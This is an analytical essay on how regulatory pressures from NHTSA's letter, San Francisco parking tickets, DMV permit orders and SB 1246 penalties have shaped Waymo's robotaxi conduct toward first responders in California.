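On July 8, Jonathan Morrison, administrator of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to driverless-vehicle developers about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. In the letter, NHTSA (2026) cited vehicles that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison refused to accept emergency scenes as rare "edge cases" and called the failure to handle them a "functional insufficiency". NHTSA is the federal agency that oversees vehicle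 defects and recalls, and this wording suggests it might treat such a failure as a safety defect, which could lead to a recall.

Morrison told companies to put resources into the problem immediately. The headline of *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) described the end of July as the deadline for a fix, but the letter only committed the agency to scheduling meetings by the end of the month to hear the companies' solutions. Morrison pointed out that human drivers who impede emergency crews face fines and even jail, but named no penalty for companies, warning only in general terms that the agency would keep using its enforcement powers.

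No account has been found of those meetings or of what any company told the agency. The closest public response was Waymo's endorsement of Representative Mullin's bill later that month, but nothing shows that the letter prompted the endorsement.

One later change, Waymo's second November recall, does match the letter's subject. It concerns intersections where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished the update on November 6, four months after Morrison's letter and five days before the DMV's order took effect.

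Waymo decided on the June recall a month before the letter, so the recall can't have been a response to it. But the recall was meant to improve how the vehicles handle emergency closures, so anyone looking only at July's changes could easily credit Morrison for it.

NHTSA can also check whether a fix worked. In November it opened a query into nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles over a late 2025 software update that was supposed to stop them from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the recorded violations happened after the update. Waymo has now had two safety problems, one with school buses and one with freeway lanes, that continued after it announced a remedy. This is a good reason to judge these pressures by later incidents and not by the number of recalls.

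Even a successful recall might only keep Waymos from driving up to fires. The letter included no request for companies to send technicians sooner once a vehicle was stuck at one.

### Parking tickets

Parking tickets are the longest-running test of small fines on robotaxis in California. Waymo received 589 in San Francisco in 2024, totaling more than $65,000, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Los Angeles issued another 75. Waymo said it would pay, and that most violations happen after a drop-off, when a vehicle pulls into a restricted zone because the alternative is stopping on a busy road or far from the rider's destination.

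The number of tickets has since grown enormously. City data that Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, took from the local publication Gazetteer SF give these totals:

| Period | Tickets in San Francisco | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | 1.6 |
| 2025 | 4,178 | 11 |
| 2026, to July 19 | 4,131 | 21 |

Much of the increase must come from a larger fleet. The data don't include the number of trips or vehicles in the city, so Waymo's parking could have improved per trip while total violations rose. But the figures do show that the fines didn't lead Waymo to cut its violations overall.

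One address suggests that Waymo hasn't tried very hard to avoid tickets. The stretch at 85 North Point Street, near Pier 39, accounts for 577 of them. At an average of about $115 each, Waymo has paid about $66,000 for stopping there, roughly what all its San Francisco tickets cost in 2024. It could presumably tell its vehicles to stop somewhere else. If there is nowhere legal nearby, the company has decided that a $115 ticket is an acceptable cost of serving tourists at the pier.

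Waymo says it is working to improve its parking and pays its tickets through a city program for fleets. The arrangement is convenient for everyone, and it looks a lot like the day-care fine in Haifa, where parents seemed to treat the charge as the price of being late.

Waymo paid the total of $957,008 for January 2025 to mid-July 2026 and kept expanding. The amount equals almost 96 maximum penalties under SB 1246, and would have paid for one technician post, staffed around the clock at $50 an hour, for more than two years. At a million California trips a month, it comes to about five cents a trip.

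The comparison somewhat understates how effective the new penalty might be. Waymo benefits from an illegal stop outside a hotel because it satisfies the rider and frees the vehicle sooner for its next trip. A robotaxi stuck in front of an ambulance earns nothing and may end up on the news. Waymo therefore already has reasons to clear the street, so a fine of the same size needs to add less incentive.

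### Notices of noncompliance

Police notices, which carry no set penalty, are harder to assess. None of the coverage reports how many police have issued since the notices began in July 2026, and the DMV's public explanation of the freeway order refers to incidents, not notices. So Koopman's hope that counting violations would be enough remains untested.

The attempt to pass the traffic break on Interstate 280 would have been an obvious reason to issue a notice. It isn't known whether an officer did, because the Highway Patrol had not commented when Maxwell wrote about the attempt.

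### How the pressures compare

Cruise is the extreme case, because it never recovered its place in the market after losing its driverless permits. Every operator in California knows this history, which probably makes any milder DMV order more frightening. But the case offers little evidence about how to get a company to improve its roadside help, because Cruise's vehicles left the streets.

| Pressure | Size | Speed | Certainty | Observed effect |
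|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMV freeway order | Every California freeway, until Waymo proves a fix | Days after the incidents | Binding at once | Freeway trips stopped; remedy unfinished on November 30 |
| NHTSA letter | No stated penalty | Meetings due within about three weeks | Depends on later enforcement | No public answers found; one related software update |
| San Francisco parking tickets | About $115 each | Immediate | High if an officer sees the vehicle | More tickets each year |
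| Notices of noncompliance | No set penalty | Operator must report within 72 hours | Up to the DMV | Unknown |
| Cruise's permits | All driverless service | Weeks | Binding at once | Service stopped |
| 30-minute penalty | Up to $10,000 per vehicle | After a lawsuit, from July 2028 | Low | None yet |

The size and speed of a penalty seem to matter most. Parking tickets are about as certain as a fine can be, but each is too small for that certainty to help much. The freeway order was large and came within days. SB 1246's penalty is larger than a ticket, but a city has to win it in court, perhaps a year or more after the blockage.

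### Which changes the pressure explains

Waymo stopped making freeway trips in California only because of the DMV's order. It was still making them on November 9, after the Burlingame and Interstate 280 incidents, and would probably have continued otherwise.

California's order very likely explains most of Waymo's decision to pause nationwide, though the cause is a little less clear here. Waymo had paused freeway trips in several markets in May, apparently by its own decision, so it might have done the same again without the order. But in November it waited until after California had acted, and it would have had difficulty telling Arizona that its vehicles were safe on freeways when California had just called them a hazard.

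It doesn't explain the two software updates, since Waymo completed both on November 6. The DMV may already have been pressing the company in private, but nobody has reported that. The recall filings are also weak evidence of pressure from California, because federal law requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect once it identifies one.

NHTSA's letter was at most part of the reason for Waymo's software update on officers' hand signals. Waymo had just had a collision, which was reason enough to change the software. The letter may have made the work more urgent, or made the company more willing to call the update a recall. The changes Waymo made after the December blackout are just as hard to attribute to one cause, because the city, the CPUC and the press were all asking questions, and the company had lost an evening's business across the city.

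No one has reported that any of these changes put more technicians on the road. Regulators have got Waymo to change where its vehicles drive and how its software behaves, but no regulator has yet made a permit depend on how fast someone reaches a stuck vehicle. Permit action can get a company to respond, but it is unclear whether it would shorten a fire crew's wait.

### When a permit restriction is too blunt

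Permit action suits a pattern of incidents much better than a single one. The DMV barred Waymo from the freeways after repeated incursions over nearly six months, but it would probably not do the same because one robotaxi had blocked one fire engine for 35 minutes while a technician sat in traffic. This is a drawback of leaving the matter to the DMV, though a reader of the table could reasonably conclude that California should have done so.

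The agency's newer powers to limit a company's fleet, area or hours allow a smaller response, but even a modest restriction affects thousands of riders who had nothing to do with the blockage. There may also be no obvious defect to correct, which would leave it unclear what the company must prove to regain its full permit. Agencies tend not to use remedies they consider excessive, and operators can expect that reluctance.

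Restrictions can also reduce safety. Waymo says its vehicles have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If the company's own comparison is even roughly right, taking robotaxis off a city's streets for a month would put some of their riders into more dangerous cars.

A fine avoids the problems of permit restrictions because a judge can set it for one vehicle and one delay, riders keep their service, and a city can act when the DMV won't. A judgment would also give the DMV a documented case to use if the same operator later showed a pattern of delays.

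This is the best argument for the 30-minute penalty, but the need to sue undermines it. If a city attorney needs five or six blockages before a case is worth filing, the penalty also depends on a pattern, and the DMV could have acted on that pattern sooner. A company that blocks a single fire engine still goes unpunished. The ticket-style enforcement that Cortese and SEIU first wanted would have been as fast as a parking ticket, with a maximum penalty nearly 90 times as large.
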